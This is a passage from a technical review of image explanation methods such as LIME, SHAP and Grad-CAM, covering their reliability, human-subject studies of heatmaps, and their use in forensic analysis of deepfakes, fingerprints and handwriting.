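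Planting a cue brings the test closer to real use. The tester adds an artificial mark to the training pictures of one class, confirms that the trained network relies on it, and checks whether the maps reveal it. The test is easy to pass if the tester knows where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested attribution maps, concept-based explanations and rankings of training examples in the harder case, where the user does not know what the cue is.

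None of the three worked reliably, and they did especially badly with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also suggested that networks relied on cues they did not use, so an analyst who searches the maps for anything suspicious can miss a real shortcut and report a false one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still detect unsuspected cues, and measures this by comparing explanations of networks trained with and without a cue. That comparison requires a network trained without the cue, which someone auditing a finished classifier rarely has.

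Someone can also deliberately build a model so that its explanations are misleading, and good results on test pictures do not rule this out.

### Why explanations and benchmarks disagree

Many users run several methods and hope that they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who work with explanations. Of these, 22 said that they almost always use more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Most of them meant that the top features, their order or their signs differed, and did not expect the scores themselves to match.

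The researchers explained a ResNet-18's predictions on PASCAL VOC photographs, using the dataset's object outlines as regions. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and 95% of their top regions in common. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which assign values to individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Neither number shows which map is right. LIME and Kernel SHAP work so similarly that the regions or the baseline can cause the same mistake in both. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Krishna and colleagues found the same division on a table of criminal records. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient × input (each gradient multiplied by the input's value), but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other.

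Users have no settled way to resolve such conflicts. In a follow-up study with explanations of a model trained on the criminal records, participants in 86% of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

*Evaluation of Similarity of Image Explanations Produced by SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM* (Yavtukhovskyi and Tretynyk, 2025) compared the three methods on a ResNet-18 trained on breast X-rays and a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The maps were mostly independent of each other, with less than half overlap on average, and the results varied considerably between the two set-ups.

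That overlap is not as poor as it sounds, because the measure is strict. Two equally large regions that share two thirds of their area have an overlap of only 0.5. The overlap also depends on how much of the picture each map highlights. Two maps that each mark a random half of the picture overlap by about 0.33, compared with about 0.14 if each marks a random quarter. Still, the finding shows that switching between these methods can change what a reader concludes about a picture.

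The same method can give conflicting maps for different networks. In their April 2026 study, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps from each of six networks and compared the averages. Grad-CAM maps from different networks had low to moderate correlations, well below those between runs of the same network. LIME maps agreed less across networks than Grad-CAM maps did. The researchers also tested a method that covers squares of three sizes at every position in the image, using one version of each network. Correlations between its maps were near zero on average, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks.

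The best networks predicted the human ratings fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.63. The ratings were too inconsistent for any model to exceed about 0.82. But networks that made similar predictions did not necessarily produce similar maps. The "non-identifiability" in the title means that how well a network predicts the ratings does not show which cues it used, let alone which cues people used.

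The maps may all be faithful, since different networks can rely on different cues. LIME's maps are the most doubtful, because its linear models reproduced only about 43% to 60% of the variation in the networks' scores. The study concerns how authentic people find pictures, rather than whether the pictures are forged. In other image work too, a map explains only one particular network, and the map for an equally accurate network might highlight a different part of the picture.

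Benchmark rankings also conflict, so they don't settle which method is best. In Herdt and colleagues' tests, whether Grad-CAM or integrated gradients won depended on whether the measure was deletion or insertion. The same was true of ShapBPT and the Partition explainer in 2026. When Zhou and colleagues compared their 2026 method with plain SHAP, the winner changed between object outlines and boxes. In 2025, Klotz and colleagues compared ten quality measures on satellite images and found randomisation and robustness measures more consistent than deletion-style ones. No single ranking holds across tests and networks, so users have to test the candidate methods on the network they want to explain, with the measure that fits their purpose.

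### A question that attributions cannot answer

A user may want to know whether the score would rise if a pixel were slightly brighter, or whether small changes to a watermark affect the score at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods cannot be relied on to answer such questions better than chance.

The theorem covers methods with two properties. The first is completeness, meaning the values assigned to the features add up to the difference between the model's score and its baseline score. The second is that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the value assigned to a feature depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

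Two conditions also apply. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image usually does for a small change in brightness. The family of possible models must be flexible enough to include models that combine the behaviour in question inside that range with a simple piecewise-linear shape outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

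An invented example with a single pixel shows why the result holds. The baseline brightness is 0 and the actual brightness is 0.5.

| Brightness | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from detector A | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| Score from detector B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Score from detector C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

SHAP and integrated gradients give the pixel 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for all three detectors. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises A's score, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged, so someone who sees only the 0.6 cannot tell which detector it came from. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any picture, any feature and any two local behaviours, there are two models that behave in those two ways but receive the same attribution. If a rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to detect a sensitive model 80% of the time, there are insensitive models for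 which the rule raises a false alarm at least 80% of the time.

The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks may behave better. The researchers tested this by training ten networks on each of three datasets of small images and changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance at predicting the effects. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, were also close to chance, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data. The experiment is a hard test for image explanations because one pixel rarely matters much. Its version of LIME added noise to pixels instead of hiding superpixels, so the result does not show that ordinary LIME maps fail to find a watermark.

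The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which all the methods give the right answer. It also does not apply to small enough changes in a smooth model, where the plain gradient works because it measures the effect of such changes. Nor does it apply when the user asks what happens if a region changes all the way to the baseline, although a Shapley value gives only an average answer to that question.

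The last option is to change the image and run the classifier again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a watermark of 10 pixels, assuming that the score never changes faster than the pixels do. About 20,000 runs, or 100 seconds at 5 ms per run, are enough to detect with more than 90% probability and no false alarms whether changing the pixels by 5% can move the score by more than 1%. If the user only wants to know whether removing the watermark changes the prediction, one more run on an edited image is enough.

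## Whether explanations help people judge a classifier

A heatmap can be faithful to a classifier and still mislead its reader. Deletion and randomisation tests cannot detect this, so researchers also measure how well people judge the classifier when shown heatmaps.

### The husky and wolf experiment

*Why Should I Trust You?* reports an early experiment of this kind, using the classifier that recognised wolves by snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately gave it this fault by training it on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students its labels for ten new pictures, including its two mistakes (a husky in snow and a wolf without snow). The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME explanations for the same pictures and answered the questions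 again.

Ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations, and three did afterwards. According to three evaluators who read the students' answers, the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. At least 13 students therefore mentioned the cue only after seeing the explanations, which is too many to attribute to chance.

The design does not rule out other reasons for the change. No separate group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and being asked the same question again may itself prompt doubts. The students also never saw a sound classifier, so the explanations might have lowered their trust in any classifier. The experiment shows that people who have taken a graduate course in machine learning can recognise a large, obvious cue when LIME highlights it, but it provides little evidence about laypeople or subtler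 cues.

### Predicting the classifier's output

Later studies asked people to predict a classifier's answers, spot its errors, find a spurious cue, or make a correct decision with its help. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of heatmaps and found that the results depended heavily on the task. Of the 47 studies that compared performance with and without explanations, 55% found that explanations improved it, 30% found that they hurt it, and 70% found no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study could find different effects under different conditions.

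Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new pictures. For each prediction, participants studied 12 similar training pictures with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw relevance propagation maps for the training pictures. Participants who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra picture out of 14. The maps did not make participants more confident.

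Even 60.7% is a poor result, because someone who predicted a detection every time would have scored 71%. The network detected the animal correctly in six pictures, missed it in four and falsely detected it in four. Participants did not know these proportions, and they expected the network to be right far more often than it was. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79% of its correct detections but only 47% of its false detections and 37% of its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues had picked images with middling class scores, so these predictions were harder than most.

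The maps changed what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84% were parts or outlines of the animal if they had seen maps, compared with 55% if they had not. People who had not seen maps mentioned background and colour more often. But someone who knows that a network responds to legs still can't tell from that how much its score will change when the legs are hidden or seen from another angle. The maps may also have drawn attention away from properties such as brightness and contrast, which a heatmap cannot mark.

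Colin and others (2022), whose work Müller reviews, ran three experiments with the same prediction task and got different results. Heatmaps helped people predict the output of a biased classifier and of one that separated two similar kinds of leaf. They did not help with a classifier that often confused two similar species of fox. The maps for its right and wrong answers probably looked nearly identical, so people could not learn anything from them.

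Showing how image regions combine can help people judge a classifier. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) tested structured attention graphs, which show how the classifier's confidence changes as parts of an image are removed. Participants had to predict the classifier's score for combinations of patches they had not seen. According to Müller, people who used these graphs identified the influential regions more accurately than people who used single heatmaps.

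### Finding a spurious cue

Heatmaps have most consistently helped people find biases. Müller reviews experiments by Adebayo and others in which participants decided whether to recommend a classifier for sale. With heatmaps, they recommended biased classifiers less often and a sound one more often. The result for the sound classifier, a comparison missing from the husky experiment, suggests that heatmaps do more than make people suspicious. But participants did not completely reject the biased classifiers.

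Heatmaps helped participants judge a classifier that relied on a spurious cue, but not one that had learned from wrong labels or had some of its weights reset. In the last two cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and judge the classifier by its predictions. The explanation method can also matter. In a study by Achtibat and others, Grad-CAM helped people report that a classifier relied on an artefact in the data, while people shown integrated gradients did no better than chance.

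Professional developers told Balayn and others that heatmaps helped them form and test ideas about what a network was using. Some stopped searching once they had found an apparent problem in a few pictures, without knowing whether it affected the rest of the data or whether other faults remained. Attribution maps also have a technical weakness. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 that the maps often failed to reveal cues the user did not already suspect.

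### Deciding whether a label is right

People who use a classifier in their work usually need to decide whether to accept its answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested how well 320 laypeople could do this, about half with ImageNet photographs and half with photographs of dog breeds. Each person judged 30 labels from a ResNet-34. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the network's confidence, and most groups also saw one kind of visual aid.

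| Added aid | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM did not help users significantly more than a map from separate software that finds the main object without using the classifier. Showing users three similar pictures from the class the network had predicted worked better than either map. For example, if the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, users could see that real lorikeets have different markings.

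On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and the similar pictures both made people significantly worse at judging the network's labels than seeing its confidence alone. Few laypeople can tell similar breeds apart, so they could not check what the aid showed them. The test was also unusually hard. The network had labeled a third of the pictures correctly and made ordinary errors on another third. The rest were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the network fail. Someone who rejected every label would have been correct about two thirds of the time, more often than any group was on the dogs.

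Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and the best heatmap group reached 88.8%. Even people shown the map made without the classifier beat the rule by at least about six points, so much of the gain may have come from drawing attention to the object rather than explaining the prediction. On dog breeds, only the group shown similar pictures beat the corresponding rule, by 82.9% to 81.1%.

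On ImageNet, five machine-learning researchers who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for six who used similar pictures. The groups are too small for a precise comparison, but familiarity with Grad-CAM clearly did not guarantee good judgements.

HIVE, an evaluation by Kim and others (2022), hides the class names so people can't rely on what they already know. In one of its tasks, participants saw a picture with four heatmaps, one for each possible class, and had to pick the correct class. They did better than random guessing overall, but that is a weak standard because only the heatmaps distinguished the four options. Müller reports that the heatmaps also led people to accept wrong predictions.

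Experts have not done much better in their own fields. Heatmaps did not improve specialists' accuracy in identifying mines in sonar images, and they usually did not help clinicians either. They have been more useful in teaching. In studies where people learning to distinguish similar categories received heatmaps as feedback, the heatmaps showed them where they needed to look, and they were more accurate in a later test.

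Most of this evidence concerns Grad-CAM. Of the studies in the review, 57% used Grad-CAM and 10% used LIME. Alqaraawi and colleagues dropped LIME after pilot tests because most participants preferred maps that followed contours. Nguyen and colleagues dropped SHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients because the maps seemed too noisy to help anyone, so results for Grad-CAM may not apply to SHAP.

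### Why a convincing heatmap can mislead

Many people take a heatmap that covers the object as a sign that the label is right. In a study by Maehigashi and others, well-placed maps led participants to agree with the classifier whether or not it was correct. Cau and others found that heatmaps made people agree more with low-confidence predictions and less with high-confidence ones. On the adversarial dog pictures, people who saw an explanation also tended to accept more wrong labels than people who saw only the classifier's confidence.

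An explanation map can highlight the right object even when the label is wrong, as Rudin's matching husky and flute maps showed. A reader who sees the dog highlighted may take this as support for the predicted breed, whereas a map that highlighted the grass would at least have led the reader to check the prediction.

Localisation scores are a poor guide to how useful an explanation is. Nguyen and colleagues compared how well each heatmap overlapped the object with how often people judged that picture correctly. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for Grad-CAM and close to zero for extremal perturbation. On dog images, it was close to zero for both methods. People's ratings are also a poor guide, since people often like explanations that do not improve their decisions. The high ratings for DSEG-LIME and ShapBPT therefore don't show that either method helps people judge a classifier.

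Heatmaps are meant to show which regions of an image influenced a prediction, but people also read them as showing why those regions mattered, and each reader can supply a different reason for the same highlight. Chu, Roy and Andreas found that heatmaps did not help people estimate ages from photographs of faces, and that deliberately distorted maps did about as well as normal ones. The participants presumably already knew where to look, but not how to estimate an age from wrinkles.

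In every study in the review that combined heatmaps with information about what the network had recognised, such as similar pictures or named concepts, the combination worked better than a heatmap alone. Many of these studies were meant to promote a new method, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The benefit is plausible, though, because a heatmap shows which parts of an image mattered but not what the network recognised in them.

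### How the display changes the judgement

The threshold used to draw a heatmap can change which regions people see. Suppose the fake-face detector's SHAP values are 0.5 for the jawline and 0.3 for the mouth. Scaling them so that the largest is 1 gives the mouth a value of 0.6. A heatmap that colours values above 0.5 shows both regions, but one that colours only values above 0.7 leaves out the mouth, even though the mouth still adds 0.3 to the score.

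Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, measured how display choices affect people's judgements of saliency maps. They divided 90 participants into three groups, who saw Grad-CAM maps as a plain mask, as contour lines or as a coloured heatmap. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw nine versions of one map, drawn with different settings, and selected all those that captured the object well. The researchers chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly, since display can make the most difference to these.

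Participants accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when the map extended beyond the object, but 2.4 when it covered too little of it. They also used a heatmap's shading to excuse imperfections. A faint area outside the object looks unimportant in a heatmap, whereas a mask shows it as strongly as everything else. For every 0.1 of additional overlap between map and object, participants accepted about 0.8 more versions of a heatmap, but only 0.4 more of a mask.

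For heatmaps, the lower cut-off had the greatest influence. All values below it get the darkest colour. People preferred a high cut-off when the map extended beyond the object and a low one when it covered too little of the object. An analyst who adjusts the cut-off until a map "looks right" is therefore likely to make it fit the object better, regardless of what the classifier relied on.

Zhao and colleagues asked only whether a map matched the object, so their results do not show how much display choices affect people's decisions about a classifier. Evidence on this is limited. Müller cites one study in which radiologists' accuracy depended on the colours and level of detail, and another in which people predicted a classifier's answers equally well from heatmaps and blurred pictures.

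### Showing a heatmap to a colleague

Anyone who shows a colleague a heatmap should include the map for the runner-up class, on the same colour scale. If the two maps look alike, as they might for the two foxes, the colleague can see that location does not explain the choice between the classes. A few training pictures from each class may then help more, if the colleague knows enough to compare them. This advice is inferred from how people misread heatmaps, not from a direct test of showing two together.

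People judging a classifier should see its failures as well as its correct answers, because they tend to overestimate how often it is right. A random selection of correct answers, false detections and misses is better than a few striking saliency maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that the maps for misses usually highlighted very little, so people have to study the image itself for what the network failed to recognise.

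The map's caption should give the class probability, the values that the darkest and brightest colours represent, any cut-off, and whether the software rescaled each picture separately. If a cut-off hides part of the map, a second copy without it shows the reader how much of the highlighted shape is due to the cut-off.

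## Use in forensic image analysis

Forensic analysts have to defend their conclusions in court, and a detector that returns only the word "fake" gives them no reasons to present. Explainability is therefore vital in forensic practice, according to van Lierop, Najdenkoska and colleagues (2026) in *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025*. The review, whose lead author works at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, covers more than 400 studies of deepfakes, which are pictures and videos created or altered with AI to show something false.

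Researchers have tried heatmaps on deepfakes, fingerprints and handwriting, using prepared collections of images rather than evidence from live cases. None of the studies described here reports a court relying on a heatmap.

### Finding the regions that change a detector's verdict

In *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, Tsigos et al. (2024) compared five explanation methods on one convolutional network. They trained it on FaceForensics++, which contains 1,000 genuine videos and 4,000 manipulated ones of four types. DeepFakes uses a neural network to replace a person's face, and FaceSwap does the same with computer graphics. Face2Face transfers another person's expressions to the face, and NeuralTextures changes the expression around the mouth.

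The test used 1,270 frames of each type. For each frame, the researchers computed a heatmap for the "fake" verdict and divided the picture into about 50 superpixels. They added faint noise to the one, two or three superpixels with the highest heatmap scores. A search algorithm adjusted the noise for up to 50 rounds, stopping early if the detector labelled the frame "real". If a heatmap marks the regions that matter most, noise in those regions should fool the detector more often. The table shows the detector's accuracy after noise was added to the top three superpixels, so lower accuracy indicates a better explanation method.

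| Type of fake | No noise | LIME | SHAP | Sobol | Grad-CAM++ | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 0.978 | 0.245 | 0.450 | 0.490 | 0.571 | 0.686 |
| Face2Face | 0.977 | 0.484 | 0.637 | 0.512 | 0.737 | 0.622 |
| FaceSwap | 0.982 | 0.559 | 0.543 | 0.574 | 0.728 | 0.734 |
| NeuralTextures | 0.924 | 0.197 | 0.344 | 0.313 | 0.432 | 0.513 |

LIME did best on three types of face manipulation, and SHAP was slightly ahead on FaceSwap. LIME's lead was much smaller when noise was added to only one region. On DeepFakes, accuracy fell to 0.735 with LIME, 0.750 with Sobol indices and 0.781 with Grad-CAM++.

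The set-up favoured LIME, which scored the same superpixels that later received the noise. The researchers had to average the other methods' heatmaps over superpixels whose borders those methods had not used. Grad-CAM++ was at a further disadvantage because its map was an average over all the convolutional layers instead of the last one, and earlier layers separate classes less well. The comparison also lacks a control with randomly chosen regions. Noise in any three superpixels may cause the detector to make errors some of the time, so without a control it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the heatmap.

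Tsigos and colleagues describe a different test by Gowrisankar and Thing, who explain the "real" verdict for a genuine frame and then add noise to the same regions of its manipulated counterpart. When Tsigos and colleagues ran this test on 150 frames of each type, Sobol indices came first on DeepFakes, Face2Face and FaceSwap, where LIME came last or second to last. SHAP came first on NeuralTextures. Tsigos and colleagues argue that users mainly need explanations of "fake" verdicts, which is reasonable for someone looking for forgeries. But a court may also have to decide whether a genuine photograph is authentic, and LIME's good results don't extend to that question.

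Both tests measure where noise can fool the detector. That may not be where the forger altered the image, so neither test shows whether a heatmap marks the altered area. Tsigos and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the altered areas only by eye, on four frames.

### Does hiding part of a face mislead the detector?

Van Lierop and colleagues consider LIME and SHAP generally unsuitable for deepfake detection, because hiding regions of an image may add new artefacts and lead to inconsistent results. Deepfake detectors rely on subtle traces of editing, and covering a region with a grey or blurred patch also edits the image.

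The only evidence they cite for this is the study by Gowrisankar and Thing, which, according to Tsigos and colleagues, hid regions to score explanations, not to produce them. Blanking or blurring parts of a face gave unexpected results and sometimes raised the detector's accuracy. The concern still applies to LIME and SHAP, since they hide regions in the same way. Tsigos and colleagues accepted this concern when they chose noise for their scoring, but they still hid regions as usual when computing heatmaps with LIME, SHAP, RISE and Sobol indices.

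Noise added to the regions LIME ranked highest fooled the detector more often than noise added to the regions chosen by Grad-CAM++, which hides no part of the image. This held for all four types of fake, although the set-up favoured LIME. The objection that hiding regions makes LIME's maps meaningless is therefore too sweeping, but a follow-up study suggests that it is partly right.

Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025) acknowledge that ordinary masking suits deepfake detectors poorly, and they replace it with a new baseline in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*. The software adds nearly invisible noise to the whole frame until the detector labels it "real". To hide a region, it then copies in the matching piece of this altered frame, so each perturbed image still looks like an ordinary face. The table gives the detector's accuracy after noise is added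 to the top three regions, first with the usual baseline and then with the new one.

| Type of fake | LIME | SHAP | Sobol | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 0.245 → 0.205 | 0.450 → 0.249 | 0.490 → 0.383 | 0.686 → 0.618 |
| Face2Face | 0.484 → 0.392 | 0.637 → 0.482 | 0.512 → 0.555 | 0.622 → 0.784 |
| FaceSwap | 0.559 → 0.378 | 0.543 → 0.430 | 0.574 → 0.506 | 0.734 → 0.830 |
| NeuralTextures | 0.197 → 0.056 | 0.344 → 0.129 | 0.313 → 0.152 | 0.513 → 0.322 |

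LIME and SHAP improved on every type, while Sobol indices improved on three types and RISE on two. However, LIME needed 20.8 seconds per frame instead of 4.4.

Some of the gain may come from the test itself, because the same search algorithm, attacking the same detector, produced both the new baseline and the noise used for scoring. Tsigos and colleagues deny that this is an overlap, because the baseline alters the whole frame and the scoring alters only the top regions. But a map that shows where this kind of noise affects the detector should naturally do well on a test that uses the same kind of noise. Pasting the matching regions of the genuine frame back into the fake and checking whether the "fake" score falls would be a more convincing test. The new baseline also has the weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues described for integrated gradients, where an imperceptibly altered baseline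 leaves traces of the alteration in the map.

The two positions also concern different material. Tsigos and colleagues tested altered faces in genuine videos, while the Interpol review concentrates on media generated entirely by AI. Neither establishes whether LIME or SHAP suits a particular detector, but an analyst can check by hiding the planned regions in, say, 100 genuine photographs of the same kind and comparing the "fake" scores before and after. If the scores rise, the detector is reacting to the filling, and the analyst needs a different baseline. The invented fake-face detector gives a completely grey picture a score of 0.1 but a completely blurred one 0.4, so blurring is the riskier choice.

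### Where the evidence is, but not why it matters

Grad-CAM doesn't hide any part of the image, so the objection about artefacts doesn't apply to it. Van Lierop and colleagues instead criticise it for showing which areas influenced a prediction but not why they matter. This criticism applies to every heatmap and is most serious when AI has generated the whole picture, because there is no altered region to find.

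*ForensicConcept* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers. One separates cats from dogs and relies on eyes, ears and other parts that a person can name. The other, the paper's own detector of generated images, is a vision transformer that relies on patches scattered over backgrounds, textures and smooth areas. An examiner who saw a map of these patches could not say what was wrong with any of them.

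The researchers therefore collected the most influential patches from many pictures and grouped them by similarity. Patches in the same group shared fine textures or edge patterns that recurred in pictures from different generators. A group of patches gives an examiner more information than a single heatmap, but it doesn't prove that the pattern is a genuine trace of AI generation. The detector may have learned a shortcut, as the researchers acknowledge.

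Another option is to show the examiner the reference pictures that the detector represents most similarly to the questioned one. Van Lierop and colleagues point out that this doesn't reveal the detector's criteria and that the result depends heavily on which reference pictures are available. They also warn that any explanation can bias an examiner by drawing attention to some parts of a picture and away from others. As a precaution, examiners can write down their own findings before looking at a heatmap.

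### RealOrRender, a demonstrator for a government agency

RealOrRender is closer to practical use than these studies. Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute, ran the project from September 2024 to May 2026 with funding from the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). According to Fraunhofer IOSB's *RealOrRender*, the tool combines an ordinary classifier with a reconstruction test. In this test, an image generator reproduces the questioned picture, and a large difference between the copy and the original suggests that the picture is real.

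The user uploads a picture to the demonstrator and receives a verdict, an explanation and a short text summary. Some explanations are heatmaps, and others mark connected segments of the picture. Fraunhofer IOSB's *Reliably Detecting and Clearly Explaining Deepfake Images* gives an overall detection rate of 85 to 91 percent. The institute plans for BSI to use the demonstrator first and expects the work to also benefit police, media companies and photo agencies.

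According to the same announcement, users can clearly understand why the tool classifies an image as real or generated. The announcement gives no evidence for this claim. It names no explanation method and reports tests only of the detection, and a detection rate doesn't measure whether a heatmap is faithful to the detector. Highlighting textures also doesn't show what the detector found in them, as in *ForensicConcept*. BSI's *Detection of Images Generated by Multi-Modal Models* (2025), the project's first report, reviews explanation techniques for this task, so BSI evidently treats explanation as part of the problem.

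### Fingerprints and three examiners

In *Application of Convolutional Neural Network for Fingerprint-Based Prediction*, Hsiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) used Grad-CAM on networks that predict from a fingerprint a person's sex and height, and which hand and finger left the print. These predictions could shorten a list of suspects or speed up a search, but they cannot identify anyone. The New Taipei City Police Department supplied fingerprint cards from 500 men and 500 women, which gave 10,000 prints.

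Three qualified examiners, with 5 to 11 years of experience, made the same predictions for 20 prints per task and then looked at the heatmaps.

| Task | VGG-16 | Examiners | Guessing | What examiners recognised in the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 79.2% | 65% | 50% | Density of the ridges |
| Left or right hand | 94.4% | 83.3% | 50% | Direction in which the ridges flow |
| Which of ten fingers | 84.8% | 40% | 10% | Nothing for index, middle and ring fingers |
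| Tall or short, men only | 63.9% | 56.7% | 50% | Nothing |

The first two results are encouraging because examiners already use ridge density and flow to make these judgements. But Grad-CAM only marked areas of the print, and the examiners supplied the terms "ridge density" and "flow" themselves. A highlight over closely packed ridges could equally mean that the network measured ridge thickness, and Hsiao and colleagues did not edit the prints to find out which property mattered. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that Grad-CAM on VGG-16 can also highlight areas that have no influence on the score, so the maps need a second check.

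The heatmaps were least helpful for identifying the finger, the task on which the network most outperformed the examiners. It was correct more than twice as often as they were, and Hsiao and colleagues concluded that it must have used features that neither the heatmaps nor the examiners could reveal. An examiner who used such a prediction in court could report the network's accuracy on test prints, but could not explain which features of the print in evidence led to the prediction.

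### Handwriting and the choice of network

A network for writer identification measures how similar two pages are and ranks the pages in a collection by their similarity to the questioned page, rather than assigning a page to a class. For this reason, Pundy, Peer and Kleber (2025) did not use LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM in *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification*. One of their methods uses gradients to mark the pixels that make a page differ from a blank white sheet. The other compares the feature maps of two pages and marks the areas that make them similar.

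The maps were tested by erasing ink in order of importance and checking whether the similarity fell faster than when ink was erased at random. The table shows the percentage of text samples from three handwriting collections in which the similarity fell faster with the gradient maps.

| Network | CVL | Firemaker | ICDAR2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.7 | 97.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.6 | 51.3 | 72.0 |
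| ResNet-20 | 12.9 | 15.6 | 15.1 |

A map with no information would score about 50. The gradient maps were therefore good on ResNet-18, little better than chance on ResNet-50 for two of the collections, and worse than chance on ResNet-20. The similarity maps scored between 7 and 26 on all three networks. Almost every map did well when the researchers restored the ink instead of erasing it, so reporting only the insertion score would have hidden the gradient maps' poor results.

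Pundy and colleagues also compared the highlights with what handwriting experts look at. According to the literature, experts compare the same letter at different places in a text. On a page that the networks matched to the correct writer, the gradient maps often marked the letters "y" and "f" in a similar way each time. On a page that the networks failed to match, no such pattern appeared for "f". The researchers conclude that the gradient maps are suitable for supporting forensic experts. Two sample pages are too little evidence for this conclusion, especially as the deletion scores depend so strongly on the network. An examiner would have to repeat the test on the network in use.

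### Heatmaps used against genuine photographs

In March 2026, social-media users circulated heatmaps to discredit authentic press photographs from the war in Iran. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes pictures that the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari took after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March. The Telegraph and The Guardian published them. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted "heatmap overlays" and answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT, and called the photographs very likely AI-generated.

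The heatmaps appear to be fabricated. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of media, believes AI generated them and pointed to a nonsensical colour legend ("Low / High / Map"). Nikos Sarris, a media verification researcher, found it unusual that they highlighted no meaningful artefacts. He added that detectors of generated images typically assess the whole picture, while maps of local artefacts are used more to detect older kinds of editing.

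Sarris's observations alone are not conclusive, because Grad-CAM can produce a local map from a detector that assesses the whole picture, and the real maps in *ForensicConcept* don't highlight meaningful objects either. A heatmap's appearance is therefore a poor guide to whether it is genuine. The clearest defect in the maps Sarris discussed was that nobody could reproduce them, since they came without a named detector, a version or any settings.

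Better evidence came from outside the disputed files. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, recorded the same scene seconds later from another position. Kouchari also posted his originals beside the edited versions, and both sets showed the same people in the same positions, with different lighting and colour.

anlen and Alimardani describe a second case that involved real forensic tools. On 9 March, The New York Times published a photograph of crowds in Tehran, and an account that called itself a research institute declared it fabricated. The account posted an error level analysis, which maps how strongly each part of a picture changes when software compresses it again. It also posted a "normal map", a device from 3D graphics that merely turns differences in brightness into colours when someone applies it to a flat photograph. The thread attracted more than 600,000 views on X. Any picture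 produces a colourful normal map, so the result could not distinguish a fake from a genuine photograph.

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

The same requirement applies to a detector's score, which is evidence only to the extent that fakes and genuine pictures receive different scores. Van Lierop and colleagues ask what a "70% synthetic" score is supposed to mean, and recommend that detectors report likelihood ratios instead. Many countries have adopted these as the standard for evaluating forensic evidence. For a detector, the formula is

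likelihood ratio = P(score if the picture is fake) / P(score if the picture is genuine)

Suppose an analyst tests the fake-face detector on 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine photographs that resemble the disputed one, and 240 fakes and 12 genuine photographs score between 0.85 and 0.95. A score in this range, such as 0.9, is then 0.240/0.012 = 20 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine photograph.

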